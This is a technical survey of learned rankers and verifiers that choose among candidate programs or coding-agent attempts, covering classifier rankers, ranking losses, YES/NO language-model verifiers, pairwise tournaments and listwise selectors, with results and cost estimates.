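Most learned rankers score each candidate using only the problem and that one program. A hundred candidates therefore need a hundred scores, which can be computed in parallel, and a system can stop sampling once a candidate scores high enough. The designs differ in what the ranker learns to predict and in how much text it can read. CodeRanker (2022) is trained to predict how programs fail, and Top Pass (2024) is trained to put a correct program at the top of the list. Since late 2024, large language models have also served as rankers, reading a coding agent's entire attempt and answering YES or NO. The generators used in the pre-2025 results are obsolete, but those results are still useful for comparing training methods.

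### Predicting how a program fails

Inala and colleagues built CodeRanker on CodeBERT, a network with 125 million parameters that had already learned from a large collection of code and its documentation. CodeBERT is an encoder, which turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and writes no text itself. CodeRanker scores a candidate in three steps:

1. It joins the problem statement and the program into one sequence, with a special marker at the start.
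2. CodeBERT computes a vector for every token. The vector of the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole sequence.
3. A newly added layer multiplies this summary by a matrix of weights, which gives one raw number per class. Softmax then gives the score as usual.

CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. The generators could write programs of up to 512 tokens, so the longest programs fill the whole input even without the problem statement.

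Inala and colleagues' new idea was to train the ranker on how a program fails, which a test run can show, as well as whether it fails. They compared five sets of labels of increasing detail. They sorted wrong outputs into nine kinds, such as an empty list, a value of the wrong type, or an integer that is off by more than 10. They sorted crashes into ten kinds, such as an undefined variable, an index beyond the end of a list, or a program that runs out of time. In the most detailed scheme, the ranker also predicts which line causes the crash. To do so, it learns one more vector, compares it with the vector of each line break in the program, and picks the best match.

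Every scheme keeps the class "correct", so the extra labels affect only training. These are the results on the 600 validation problems. "Runs" means the ranker's first choice finishes without an error, whether or not its output is correct.

| Labels | Codex: correct | Codex: runs | GPT-Neo 125M: correct | GPT-Neo 125M: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranker | 26.0% | 69.7% | 1.4% | 41.1% |
| Correct or wrong | 37.6% | 83.4% | 4.2% | 56.0% |
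| Correct, wrong output or crash | 39.6% | 87.0% | 5.7% | 78.4% |
| Same, with nine kinds of wrong output | 36.5% | 81.8% | 6.5% | 58.9% |
| Same, with ten kinds of crash | 38.6% | 87.5% | 5.7% | 74.7% |
| Ten kinds of crash plus the faulty line | 37.1% | 88.3% | 6.5% | 87.6% |

The three-class scheme was best for the two stronger generators, Codex and GPT-J. Kinds of crash plus the faulty line won for GPT-Neo 1.3B, and kinds of wrong output won for GPT-Neo 125M. (The paper's prose swaps these last two winners. For GPT-Neo 125M the two schemes tie at 6.5%, so little depends on it.)

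Inala and colleagues conclude that harder classification tasks regularise better when more of the training programs are wrong, because they keep the network from relying on accidental features of its few correct examples. This is plausible because nearly all of GPT-Neo 125M's training programs are wrong, and error types train the network to distinguish among them, which two-class labels do not. Codex's training set has many more correct programs, and there two of the four detailed schemes did worse than two-class labels. But the best and worst schemes are only about 19 problems apart for Codex and 14 for GPT-Neo 125M, and most of these results come from single training runs.

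CodeRanker is better at spotting crashes than wrong answers. For Codex, the three-class ranker cuts the share of choices that crash from 30.3% to 13.0%, but the share that run and give a wrong answer rises from 43.7% to 47.4%, because the ranker replaces some crashing programs with ones that run but are wrong. Among the choices that run, the correct share rises from 37% to 46%, so the ranker also learns something about wrong answers. On the harder APPS test problems, however, this share stays at about 6%. Avoiding crashes can also do little to increase the number of correct choices. With GPT-Neo 125M, the two schemes that tie at 6.5% correct choose programs that run 59% and 88% of the time.

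Two published examples show that detailed labels can help a ranker or mislead it. In one, a program crashes when it tries to join a list into a string because the list contains numbers. The ranker with plain labels classified the program as correct, while the ranker whose labels included crash types and lines correctly predicted a type error on line 1. In the other, a loop looks as if it runs one step past the end of a list, but the program passes every test. The ranker with plain labels accepted it, and the other four predicted a crash.

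A larger network did not help. A ranker built on GPT-Neo 1.3B reached 38.6% on Codex's programs after almost four days on 16 GPUs, when its training became unstable. The smaller CodeBERT ranker reached 39.6% after 12 hours on the same number of GPUs.

### Writing out the error

An error type such as "IndexError" leaves out much of what a test run shows. In *Sifting through the Chaff*, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a ranker called RankEF to describe the rest in words. Its target texts follow fixed templates. For a crash, the text gives the line number, the code on that line, the error message and the error type. For a wrong output, it gives the input, the expected output and the actual output.

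RankEF starts from CodeT5+, a network with 770 million parameters that has both an encoder and a decoder, the part that writes text. During training the encoder serves two tasks at once. A small classifier uses its vectors to choose among "correct", "wrong output" and "crash", and the decoder uses them to write the feedback. The total loss is

L = 0.1 × classification loss + 0.9 × feedback-writing loss

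so most of the weight is on explaining the failure. When RankEF ranks new candidates, it uses only the encoder and the classifier. It neither runs the programs nor writes any feedback.

Sun and colleagues retrained CodeRanker's three-class version on the same CodeT5+ network, so RankEF's larger size can't explain its advantage. They tested both on the APPS test problems for which at least one of the generator's 100 programs was correct, so their figures measure how often a ranker picks a correct program when there is one to pick. With programs from CodeLlama 7B, a random choice was correct 15.0% of the time, CodeRanker's choice 18.0% and RankEF's 23.1%. RankEF was ahead for all nine generators they tried. With a small CodeGen model, its relative advantage over CodeRanker grew with difficulty, from 13% on introductory problems (18.5% against 16.4%) to 67% on competition problems (5.1% against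 3.1%).

These results support the idea behind CodeRanker and suggest that its labels captured only part of the useful information. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the content of the feedback, because any second training task might help a network that has few correct examples to learn from.

### Training on the top of the list

CodeRanker and RankEF both learn to classify programs. Lyu and colleagues instead derive the loss for their ranker, Top Pass, from the user's only concern, which is whether a correct program ranks near the top.

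Suppose the user will test the k programs with the highest scores. Sort the correct programs by score and call them C₊₁, C₊₂ and so on, and do the same for the wrong ones, C₋₁, C₋₂ and so on. The user succeeds exactly when the best correct program outscores the k-th best wrong one, because then at most k − 1 wrong programs are above it. If f is the ranker's score,

ranked pass@k for one problem = [ f(C₊₁) > f(C₋ₖ) ]

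where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. For k = 1, the best correct program must beat every wrong one.

Training can't use this expression directly. The bracket stays at 0 or 1 when the scores change slightly, so it gives the network no direction in which to improve. It also depends on a single correct program per problem, which Lyu and colleagues found too little for a ranker that has to generalise. They therefore keep the top fraction p of the correct programs and the top fraction q of the wrong ones, and compare every pair:

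L_rank = Σ over kept correct i, Σ over kept wrong j, of ℓ(z), with z = f(C₊ᵢ) − f(C₋ⱼ)

The function ℓ should be large when the correct program scores below the wrong one and should shrink as the correct program's score rises above the wrong one's. The cutoff p is meant to exclude likely false positives, and the cutoff q focuses training on wrong programs that a ranker could mistake for correct. Lyu and colleagues set p to 0.9 and q to 0.5 for CodeContests, and p to 0.7 and q to 0.6 for APPS.

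This loss no longer contains k. In a pool of 200 programs with 10 correct, the CodeContests settings keep 9 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, and the loss is lowest when each of the 9 scores higher than all 95. This is a much stricter requirement than ranking one correct program first. The loss is closer to an ordinary pairwise ranking loss that skips the easiest comparisons than to pass@k.

The full loss adds a classification term, which is the usual cross-entropy:

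L = L_rank + 0.3 × L_class

The classification term also lets the ranker learn from pools without a correct program, where L_rank has no pairs to compare. Both terms seem to help. With DeepSeek-Coder's programs for CodeContests, ranked pass@1 was 7.3% with the classification term alone, 7.9% with the ranking term alone and 9.7% with both.

A pool of five shows how the ranking term works:

| Candidate | Label | Score |
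|---|---|---|
| X | wrong | 1.2 |
| A | correct | 1.0 |
| Y | wrong | 0.4 |
| B | correct | −0.5 |
| Z | wrong | −2.0 |

X ranks first, so a user must test two programs to succeed. Lyu and colleagues name the squared hinge as their ℓ, which is (1 − z)² when z is below 1 and zero otherwise. If p is one half and q is two thirds, only A, X and Y remain. A trails X by 0.2, so the loss for this pair is 1.2², or 1.44. A leads Y by 0.6, which adds a loss of 0.4², or 0.16, for a total of 1.60.

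The slope of the squared hinge is −2(1 − z), which is −2.4 for the first pair and −0.8 for the second. Training therefore pushes A up with a strength of 3.2, X down with 2.4 and Y down with 0.8. A step of one tenth that size moves A to 1.32, X to 0.96 and Y to 0.32. A now ranks first, and the loss has fallen to 0.41. If all six pairs had counted, the initial loss would have been 12.50, with 10.90 of it from B. Most of the update would then have come from B, although the user only needed A to move past X.

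However, Lyu and colleagues print ℓ as (1 − z)² for every z, which, unlike the squared hinge, also penalises a correct program for winning by more than 1. Suppose q were 1, so that Z counted too. A leads Z by 3.0, which gives a loss of 0 under the squared hinge but 4 under the printed formula. The printed formula would then push A down with a strength of 4 and up with a strength of only 3.2. The same small step would take A to 0.92 and X to 0.96, so the wrong program would still rank first. The two formulas agree if the scores are probabilities, because no lead can then exceed 1. Lyu and colleagues describe the score only as the output of a classification head, so it is unclear whether the mismatch affected their training. In a reimplementation with unbounded scores, using the hinge avoids the problem.

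Top Pass uses the same CodeBERT network as CodeRanker. These are its main results, choosing among 200 candidates:

| Problems and generator | No ranker | CodeRanker | Top Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, ChatGPT | 2.9% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-Coder | 5.2% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| APPS, DeepSeek-Coder | 17.3% | 19.1% | 20.4% |

On the 165 CodeContests problems, Top Pass leads CodeRanker by two problems with ChatGPT and four with DeepSeek-Coder. Even if Top Pass solved four problems that CodeRanker missed, and CodeRanker solved none that Top Pass missed, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The APPS result is stronger evidence. Top Pass leads there by 1.3 points, or about 65 of the 5,000 problems, which would be statistically significant unless the two rankers had different outcomes on more than about 1,100 problems.

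The CodeRanker baseline in the table was probably a plain classifier without the error types that Inala and colleagues had found helpful. Lyu and colleagues describe it as a binary classifier, and its results with DeepSeek-Coder are identical to those of Top Pass without the ranking term. The table shows that a ranking loss beats plain classification, but not whether it beats detailed error labels or whether combining the two would work better.

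### A language model that answers YES or NO

A network that reads 512 tokens is too limited to judge a coding agent's attempt at a task, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens of commands, file contents and edits. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead used a large language model as the ranker in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 repair tasks from real Python projects, each with tests and an environment for running the code.

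Their verifier is a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters. It receives the record of an attempt and learns to produce a single token, YES if the attempt solved the task and NO if it did not. The score comes from the probabilities of these two tokens. If ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are their log-probabilities,

r = exp(ℓ_yes) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no))

For example, if the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.20, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, and the 0.20 that went to other tokens is ignored. This is still a two-class classifier trained with cross-entropy. Unlike CodeRanker's, its output layer comes from the language model, so training starts with a model that can already answer questions about code.

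Pan, Wang and colleagues trained their verifier on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed attempts of at most 32,000 tokens each. On SWE-bench Verified, their agent solved 20.6% of the tasks with one attempt and 32.0% when the verifier chose among 16. A perfect verifier would have reached 42.8%, so theirs achieved about half of the possible gain. With so few examples, training only a small set of added weights worked better than updating the whole model (29.8% against 27.2% with eight attempts). *R2E-Gym* (2025) used the same YES-or-NO template with a 14-billion-parameter model and the same 32,000-token limit.

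Shum and colleagues built SWE-RM with the same template and score formula but scaled up almost everything else. They trained it on about 100,000 attempts from some 170 projects, compared with 2,636 attempts from 11 projects for the SWE-Gym verifier. Its input is the full interaction followed by the final patch, and can be up to 256,000 tokens long. The model is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, of which each token uses only about 3 billion.

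With 32 attempts per task, SWE-RM raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max, gains of 52 and 38 tasks out of 500. Given the same attempts, the SWE-Gym verifier reached 51.2% and 65.4%, slightly worse than no selection.

Much of that difference may come from the length of text each ranker can read. Shum and colleagues varied the limit for their own ranker and counted an attempt as unscored if it did not fit:

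| Longest input (tokens) | Attempts that could be scored | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The solve rates match those for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of tasks without selection. At 32,000 tokens, the limit of the SWE-Gym verifier, SWE-RM gains almost nothing because it can score only one attempt in eight. Its lead over the older verifier is then 2 points, compared with 9.2 points at full length. So the extra training data probably account for less of the improvement than the headline comparison suggests, at least until the token limit is high enough for the ranker to score the attempts. The last doubling of that limit adds 1.4 points while making only another 0.5% of attempts scorable. This gain is larger than expected, but it amounts to seven tasks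 and could easily be noise.

Researchers call these rankers execution-free because they run no code themselves. But the record of an attempt contains the output of every command the agent ran, often including its own tests and their error messages. A ranker that reads this record therefore has evidence from execution that CodeRanker did not have, though the agent chose which tests to run and may have chosen poorly.

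### Open critics for coding agents in 2026

SWE-RM's training data is labeled by running tests, but most of the work people give to coding agents has no such tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a ranker on about 150,000 pieces of real work done with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The outcome label was the fraction of the agent's code that survived into the final version of the project, and only 4% of the pieces had a usable one. To learn from the rest, they had the language model o3 mark each piece for 24 features, such as "insufficient testing", "misunderstood intent" or a frustrated reply from the user. The ranker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learns to predict these features along with success.

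Like CodeRanker, this method uses descriptions of how an attempt went wrong to teach the ranker more when success labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues tested it on 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed. Choosing at random was correct 57.9% of the time. The ranker trained on success labels alone reached 63.6%, and the one that also learned the 24 features reached 73.8%, even though both had an AUC of 0.62 over all attempts. A ranker trained only on SWE-Gym tasks reached 45.6%, worse than choosing at random.

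The 15.9-point gain covers only the tasks on which selection could make a difference, and over all 500 tasks it is about 4.7 points. The pools also mixed attempts by two generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With four attempts drawn from the mixture, the gain was 14.8 points, but with four attempts from a single generator it was 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Much of the 15.9-point gain therefore probably comes from preferring one generator's attempts to the other's, which would not help someone who samples from a single model. When the ranker learned to predict the fraction of code that survived, rather than just whether all of it survived, the share of its choices that were correct fell to 45.6%.

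OpenHands has publicly released the weights of this critic. The OpenHands documentation describes the critic built into its product as "highly experimental". Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, credited an earlier OpenHands critic, from April 2025, with helping the agent reach a leading score on that benchmark.

Other rankers write an analysis before giving a verdict. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, built their verifier from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. They showed GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and asked it to explain what made the difference. They trained the verifier on 10,390 attempts with such explanations, then used reinforcement learning on a much larger set, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The finished model ends its analysis with YES or NO.

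The verifier's accuracy on 43,445 test attempts rose from 57% before training to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. Only the second stage produced a useful improvement, because 66% of the attempts were successful and always answering YES would also have scored 66%. On the subset of tasks from R2E-Gym, the finished model scored 62%, below the 68% it would have scored by always answering YES. Across all attempts, it recognised 85% of the successful ones but only 64% of the failed ones, and a ranker needs to catch failures when most attempts look plausible. Hu and Chong have not yet tested it at choosing among several attempts at one task. It would also need a way to break ties for that, because a YES alone does not rank the attempts it accepts.

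### What a score costs

Scoring one candidate takes roughly two arithmetic operations per network parameter for each token in the input. This estimate leaves out the attention mechanism, which compares tokens with one another and accounts for a growing share of the computation as inputs get longer.

| Ranker | Active parameters | Tokens read | Operations per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRanker, Top Pass | 125 million | up to 512 | 0.13 trillion |
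| SWE-Gym verifier | 32 billion | up to 32,000 | 2,000 trillion |
| SWE-RM | 3 billion | about 50,000 | 300 trillion |
| OpenHands critic (2026) | 4 billion | about 38,000 | 300 trillion |

The 50,000-token figure for SWE-RM is an estimate based on the length of most attempts, which is between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. On these numbers, SWE-RM needs more than 2,000 times as much computation per candidate as the CodeBERT rankers, but less than a sixth as much as the SWE-Gym verifier needs for a full-length input.

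Measured times are consistent with the large difference. Lyu and colleagues report about 1.8 seconds to rank 200 programs, or 9 milliseconds each. Wang and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds per attempt for their critic and 17 seconds for o3, a reasoning model, to mark the same features. Shum and colleagues say that a longer input hardly affects SWE-RM's response time, because the model reads the whole prompt in parallel and writes only one token. The total computation still grows with length, so longer inputs would still slow a busy server. Shum and colleagues also estimate that the 256,000-token version needs about twice the GPU memory of a 32,000-token one, and that two A100 GPUs are enough to run it.

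Ranking short programs adds negligible computation. A generator the size of DeepSeek-Coder, with 33 billion parameters, needs about 33 trillion operations to write a 500-token program, some 250 times what CodeBERT needs to score it. For agents, each extra candidate is a complete attempt at the task. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost of n candidates at n times the cost of one attempt, plus the cost of scoring. In its test, the generator also judged its own three attempts, without any training as a ranker. Scoring each candidate added 17% of the cost of an attempt for MiniMax-M2.7 and 40% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 75.9% for MiniMax-M2.7, at 3.5 times the cost of a single attempt, and from 72.6% to 74.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 4.2 times.

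Zou and colleagues propose judging individual actions during a single attempt. A trained model with 4 billion parameters scores the agent's next action, and the agent considers alternatives only if the score is low, which happens at fewer than 4% of steps. With this method, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.2% of the tasks at 1.09 times the original cost, not counting the small model's computation. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) also trains small critics to guide a coding agent as it works, and pairs the same critic with six different agents.

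## Rankers that compare candidates with one another

A ranker can also read several candidates together and compare them with one another. A pairwise ranker compares two programs at a time, and a separate procedure turns the results into an order. A listwise ranker reads all or a large part of the pool and picks the best program. Whether either method chooses better than scoring each program separately depends a good deal on where those separate scores come from.

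### Why isolated scores can fail

Scoring each program separately helps in choosing one only if an 8 for one program means the same as an 8 for another. A trained classifier meets this condition in principle, because training ties its score to the probability that the program is correct. Its scores also take so many values that ties are rare. A language model that is simply asked to rate each program from 1 to 10 has not been trained to match its ratings to that probability, and its ratings tie more often.

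Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had a small Qwen3 model rate 16 of its own programs for a LiveCodeBench problem. The model gave 12 of them the maximum score of 10, though only 4 were correct. The top-ranked program was a brute-force solution that passed the examples but timed out on large inputs. On another problem, the model gave the only correct program an 8 and a wrong one a 10.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how common such ties are, using chat answers instead of programs. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two similar answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Choosing among four answers by these scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4%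 and raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%, though 500 very easy pairs inflate both shares. When the isolated scores had tied although one answer was better, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that its coarse scores had tied.

Comparing candidates also gives the judge evidence that it lacks when it rates one alone. If two programs print different outputs for the same input, at most one is right, and the judge can concentrate on the step where they differ. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, give an example from mathematics. A wrong solution assumed that three positive numbers were all greater than 1. The judge gave it a 10 in 19 of 20 ratings on its own, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 ratings in random groups of four. In one of these groups, another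 solution had used numbers below 1, and the judge checked whether the problem allowed that.

### A tournament of pairs

Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 calls for N candidates, or 120 calls for 16. V1-Infer, the selection procedure of Singh and colleagues, uses between N and 3N calls. It needs no ranker training, because the generator judges its own programs. In each call the model reads the problem and two programs, reasons about them, and rates both from 1 to 10, and the program with the higher rating wins.

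Not all wins count equally. If the ratings of programs i and j are rᵢ and rⱼ, the comparison has the weight

wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ)

where τ is 0.1. Let vᵢⱼ be 1 if program i wins, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 if it loses. The score of program i is its weighted win rate over all its comparisons:

μᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

A win by 9 to 3 therefore counts six times as much as a win by 8 to 7. The floor τ matters only for ties, since the smallest nonzero difference between two whole-number ratings already gives a weight of 0.11.

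The calls go to two phases:

1. **Coverage.** The procedure pairs the programs at random, then keeps adding comparisons until each program has met at least two opponents. It matches a program that has met too few with the new opponent whose current score is closest.
2. **Swiss refinement.** The remaining calls follow the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players with similar records meet and nobody is eliminated. The procedure sorts the programs by score and goes down the list, pairing each one with the closest-scoring free program among the next eight.

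Here is a tournament with four programs, of which only C is correct, and a budget of six calls:

| Round | Pair | Ratings | Weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coverage) | A and B | 8, 5 | 0.33 | A |
| 1 (coverage) | C and D | 9, 3 | 0.67 | C |
| 2 (coverage) | A and C | 8, 7 | 0.11 | A |
| 2 (coverage) | B and D | 4, 4 | 0.10 | tie |
| 3 (Swiss) | A and C | 4, 9 | 0.56 | C |
| 3 (Swiss) | B and D | 4, 4 | 0.10 | tie |

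After round 1, A and C each have a score of 1 and B and D have 0, so A is compared with C in round 2 and wins narrowly. A's score is now 1.00 and C's is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.11), or 0.86, while B and D are far behind at 0.12 and 0.07. A and C are still the closest pair, so they are compared again, and this time the judge identifies A's error. C's score rises to 1.22/1.33, or 0.92, and A's falls to 0.44/1.00, or 0.44. Both have won two of their three comparisons, so counting wins alone would have left them tied.

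The rematch follows the published pseudocode, which looks for the smallest difference in score and prefers new opponents only to break ties, although the paper's prose suggests that no two programs are compared twice. Even with the weights, a program that has won every comparison scores 1 however narrow its wins, which is how A led after round 2.

### Results at equal budget

With 16 candidates per problem, V1-Infer did better than rating each candidate separately on a 1-to-10 scale on every code benchmark that Singh and colleagues tried. On the 165 problems of CodeContests, it raised the share solved from 66.1% to 73.3% for the open model GPT-OSS-20B, or 12 more problems, and from 39.4% to 46.1% for the small Qwen3 model. On an earlier LiveCodeBench set of 279 problems, the gains were 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 4.3 points for Qwen3.

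These tests give both methods the same candidates, but V1-Infer may make up to 48 calls to compare them, while isolated scoring makes 16. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested the methods with the same total number of calls. A total of 64 calls per problem is enough to write and rate 32 programs with isolated scoring, or to write 16 and make 48 comparisons with V1-Infer. For the Qwen3 model, isolated scoring averaged about 33% across the code benchmarks, and V1-Infer averaged 45%.

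On SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 bug reports and then judged them, seeing only the report and the patches. Taking the first patch solved 26.3% of the tasks, isolated scoring solved 28.3%, and V1-Infer solved 33.3%. Isolated scoring may have helped so little because of ties. In all five examples the paper prints, the isolated ranking contains long runs of patches in the order the model wrote them, as it would if the system broke ties by position. Comparison did worse on one Django bug, where isolated scoring chose a short, correct patch and V1-Infer chose a longer one that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that a complicated patch can look more thorough beside a simple one.

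The equal-budget test leaves out the obvious alternative of rating each program several times and averaging the ratings. Averages take more values than single ratings, so fewer programs tie. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this with 128 candidates per problem, counting every token each method read or wrote. On the 131 problems of a recent LiveCodeBench set, repeated isolated ratings, V1-Infer and random groups of four reached similar peak accuracy. On mathematics and puzzles, groups of four beat the best alternative by 2 to 7 points. So V1-Infer's large advantage on code comes partly from comparing it with a single rating per program.

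The value of the Swiss pairing is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues found that it scored 76.3% on the same 131 problems, compared with 72.5% for random pairing, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave consistent rankings sooner, probably because close pairs are harder to judge. However, V1-Infer made fewer systematic errors on code.

They separate the two kinds of error with a short calculation. Take a correct and a wrong program, and let p be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high. Then

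p = p² + p(1 − p)

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging more ratings pushes p toward 0 if the correct program has the higher average rating, and toward 1 if the wrong one does. The variance disappears in both cases, but in the second the judge is now reliably wrong. After 20 rounds of scoring in groups of four, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and benchmark.

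A better judge can reduce the bias. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 57.0% to 71.6% when GPT-OSS-20B judged the programs written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, instead of the Qwen model judging its own. None of the procedures that rearrange the comparisons produced as large a gain on code.

### Training one model to write and to compare

V1-PairRL trains a model to compare programs while it is learning to write them. At each training step the model writes four solutions to a programming problem, and tests label them. The same model then judges pairs of these solutions. The training objective adds a reward for accurate judgements to the usual reward for correct programs.

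For each pair, the system rescales the model's two ratings to values v between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct program and y = 0 for a wrong one, the judging reward is

r = ½ Σ over both programs of [ |v − y| ≤ 0.2 ] × (1 − |v − y|)

where the bracket is again 1 or 0. Suppose the correct program gets 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3. The order is right, but only the first rating is close enough to earn anything, so the reward is 0.45. Lowering the second rating to 0.1 doubles it to 0.90. The model thus learns to give absolute verdicts on two programs that it reads together, and the reward never mentions which one won.

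Singh and colleagues added the threshold of 0.2 because the model otherwise drifted toward rating everything 0.5. Without the threshold, that rating earns 0.5 whether or not the program is correct, which is as much as a blind guess earns on average when half the programs are correct. With the threshold, it earns nothing. They also excluded pairs of two wrong programs, because a model rewarded for judging such pairs can make the task easy by writing empty programs, which are obviously wrong.

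They trained the small Qwen3 model this way on 24,000 problems and compared it with a version trained only to write. The second version wrote eight solutions per problem and judged none, which made the comparison fair in its use of samples. Without any selection, joint training raised pass@1 by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two LiveCodeBench sets and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. When both models also chose among 16 programs with V1-Infer, the jointly trained one still scored higher, by 3.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench. That lead is less than a point larger than the gain in pass@1, so most of it could come from writing better programs.

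V1-PairRL also beat a third version, trained to write programs and rate them one at a time, by 6.5 to 7.3 points after selection. The same caution applies to this comparison. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL's pass@1 was already about 6 points higher, which accounts for most of its 7.3-point lead there.

### Choosing from a list

GenSelect makes the whole choice in one model call. The model reads the problem and a numbered list of solutions, reasons about them, and ends with the number of the one it judges best. Large models do this fairly well from a prompt alone. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do it.

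The same model wrote programs for problems with unit tests, and each program was labeled by running the tests. The programs were then grouped into lists of up to 16 candidates, with at least one correct program in each list and no more than half correct. Lists longer than 16,000 tokens were dropped.

The model earns a reward when it names a correct program. At most half the candidates are correct, so picking at random succeeds at most half the time. The model also has no equivalent of answering "False" to everything, which ruined some of the verifiers described earlier. The labels exist before training starts, so checking an answer requires looking up only one label, and the system runs no code during reinforcement learning.

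These results are for LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, with eight programs per problem from the 1.7-billion-parameter generator. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Who chose | Correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (pass@1) | 33.5% | 0% |
| 1.7B model, untrained | 34.7% | 10% |
| 1.7B model, trained on mathematics | 36.5% | 25% |
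| 1.7B model, trained on code | 36.8% | 28% |
| 4B model, untrained | 39.7% | 51% |
| 8B model, untrained | 41.2% | 64% |
| Perfect choice | 45.6% | 100% |

Training nearly triples the share of the gap that the small model closes, but a larger model without the training does far better. On mathematics the picture is different. The small model trained on mathematics closed 80% of the gap on the 2024 AIME, a school competition, and roughly matched the untrained 8B model. (On programs by the larger Qwen3 models, the code-trained selector gained less than a point over pass@1.)

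Toshniwal and colleagues offer two reasons why the gain is smaller for code. Unit tests give noisier labels than checking a mathematical answer does, and a judge of code has more to consider, including the algorithm, edge cases, time limits and implementation details.

The table supports the second reason better. The model trained on mathematics was trained without unit-test labels, yet it chose programs about as well as the model trained on code. If noisy labels were the main obstacle, clean labels should have helped more. Perhaps both models mainly learned to do the selection task, which the untrained model did poorly, and were then limited by how well a model of this size can interpret programs.

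### Which parts of the training matter

Training such a ranker with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write long analyses throughout training. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) removed one part of the training recipe at a time to see what each contributes. Their rankers read two to five programs for a contest problem, of which exactly one is fully correct, and pick the best. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 such sets of programs.

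The full recipe has three parts. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens before it answers, learns from analyses it has just written (on-policy training), and learns from its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. Wrong verdicts here are the ranker's errors, not the wrong programs in the lists. The table gives the average accuracy over four test sets (random choice scores 32.1%) and the points lost when each part is removed.

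| Training | 1.5B model | 14B model | Cost per training step, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 80.5% | $37 |
| Short reasoning | −9.0 | −26.3 | $9 |
| Analyses collected in advance | −23.3 | −6.7 | $7 |
| Right verdicts only | −12.1 | about −12.6 | $13 |

As the model grows, long reasoning matters more and on-policy training matters less. The 1.5B model trained on analyses collected in advance did worse than chance, largely because only 43% of its outputs contained a readable answer. At 14B, the same method scores within 7 points of the full recipe at less than a fifth of the cost. It matches or slightly beats the full recipe on near-miss programs, which pass at least 70% of the tests.

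The version with short reasoning also started from a different base model, so its drop in performance can't be attributed to short reasoning alone. But with the same starting model, raising the limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens improved the 14B ranker from 62.7% to 80.5%.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues then tested 21 rankers on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, each with 16 candidate programs from an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Random choice was correct 15.6% of the time, and perfect choice would have been correct 26.2%. The best ranker reached 24.8%, which closes 87% of the gap. GenSelect closed only 28%, but under harder conditions. Its small model judged programs from a model of equal ability, while the larger rankers here started from reasoning models that were probably better at programming than the generator.

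### Comparing an agent's next actions

SWE-VERIFIER, the small model described earlier that scores a coding agent's next action, compares candidate actions at a single step. When a low score leads the agent to propose alternatives, the model scores them all and picks the best.

The comparison takes place mainly in the training data. Zou and colleagues started from 500 successful attempts by two strong models. At each step they sampled five possible actions from weaker and stronger models, discarded near-duplicates and carried out the rest to get their results. GPT-5.6 then read each group of actions with the results, wrote a common set of criteria and scored every action by it. The small model learned from 30,000 of these scores. In use, it has to predict what an action will do before the action is carried out.

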